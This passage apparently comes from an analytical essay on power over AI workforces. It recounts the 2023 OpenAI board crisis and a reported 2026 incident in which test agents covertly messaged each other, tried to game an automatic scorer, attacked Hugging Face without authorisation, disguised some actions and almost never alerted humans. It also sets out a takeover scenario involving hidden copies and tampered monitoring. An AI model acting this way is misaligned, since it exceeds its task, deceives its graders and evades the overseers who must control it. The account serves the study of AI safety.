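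The board also suffered because it gave the staff very little explanation and because the crisis threatened a share sale in which many of them were about to sell at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. One of the directors who had dismissed Altman kept his seat, so the board's defeat was not total. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, when a law firm finished reviewing the affair. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

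Forethought treats a leader's need for other people as a check on his power. But OpenAI's staff used their power to restore Sam Altman after the board had lawfully dismissed him. If AI systems had been doing most of the work, the staff's letter would have mattered much less, and the outcome would have depended on whose instructions the systems ranked highest. If they had ranked Altman's highest, he could have told them to lock the directors out. If OpenAI had trained them to follow the board's lawful decisions, his dismissal would probably have taken effect within minutes. A lab's internal rules about whom its AI obeys could therefore become more important than its company charter.

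### The attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents separate tasks and tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks discovered they could leave each other messages in an internal system for storing software.

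*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work at METR, which tests AI systems, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

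No human had told the agents to carry out the attack. They had already found a way to get the answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Most joined the attack at least partly to look for information about the scorer. They were wrong about how OpenAI scored the test, so the attack could not have improved their results.

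The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that investigators sampled had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

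Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. An agent left the first note for others on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI. After an outage in early July, engineers rebuilt the storage system, which also erased the messages. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. Hugging Face shut the attackers out on 13 July. OpenAI's security team did not detect the agents until 19 July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

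80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the first known case in which a company's AI systems escaped its control and did something that would be a serious felony for a human. The main facts are well supported, since OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on them, but the agents' motives are less certain. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

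### Owning the agents without directing them

For several days, OpenAI was not deciding what many of the agents did, even though it owned the deployment, had the weights, had written the original instructions and could have stopped the agents at any time. Its power to stop them was of little use while the people who could have done so didn't know what was happening. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

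The agents did not gain lasting control either. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and early on 12 July many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, and OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. The agents put a lot of work into deceiving the automatic scorer but rarely seemed to try to hide from people.

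OpenAI had also run the test without many of its usual safeguards. In later tests, it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to break into other systems. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own findings, made in hindsight, but they suggest that ordinary precautions could have prevented much of the harm.

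To keep control for months or years, an AI system would need copies running where nobody would find or stop them. Some researchers fear that this could begin inside a lab. A group of agents might hide some copies, interfere with the monitoring and influence the training of later models, while the lab unknowingly supplied the chips and gave those models more and more of its work. The July agents showed some of the necessary abilities. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had disguised, though the examples the investigators found were small tests. The incident does not show that agents could keep such a scheme going once people were looking for it.

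The scenario's algorithm could make unwanted behaviour last longer. Today, an agent normally keeps nothing it has learned once its run ends, so the agent that started the July message board wrote up its findings for another agent to continue. Copies that learned as they ran would keep such lessons in their weights. Training at OpenAI may already have had a similar effect. The model behind most of the attack was trained while the earlier message board existed, and unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to that model, although nobody had intended to teach this behaviour.

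### Leaders and the AI system on the five criteria

The head of the lab that made the breakthrough would be among the first to know about it, while a president would depend on what officials and companies told him. Either could decide in minutes, but an organisation today can take months to carry out a decision. An AI workforce would shorten that delay and leave people fewer chances to object.

An individual can have a clearer purpose than a company or a public with conflicting aims. But nobody could personally instruct a million copies of an AI, so even a dictator would have to leave most of the details to it. Leaders also own few of the resources they command. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, he would have needed Microsoft's chips to start again. Elon Musk is in a stronger position because he leads a company with both a lab and data centres.

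Boards, voters and courts can replace leaders, but the OpenAI crisis shows that a loyal staff can make this much harder. An AI workforce that obeyed only one person could make it harder still, because it would stay loyal however that person behaved. This might matter most after ten years, when an elected president would normally have left office.

The AI system itself would act extremely quickly. As the July attack gathered pace, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Their awareness was less impressive, because they misunderstood the test they were trying to pass, though they noticed opportunities that people had missed. They cooperated, but only to get a better test score, and they sometimes got in each other's way.

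An AI system has only the chips and electricity that people give it or that it can steal. One year after the breakthrough, its owners could probably still shut it down and use another model or go back to human staff. After ten years that might be much harder, if hospitals, power grids and factories had come to depend on it and few people still knew how to do its work.
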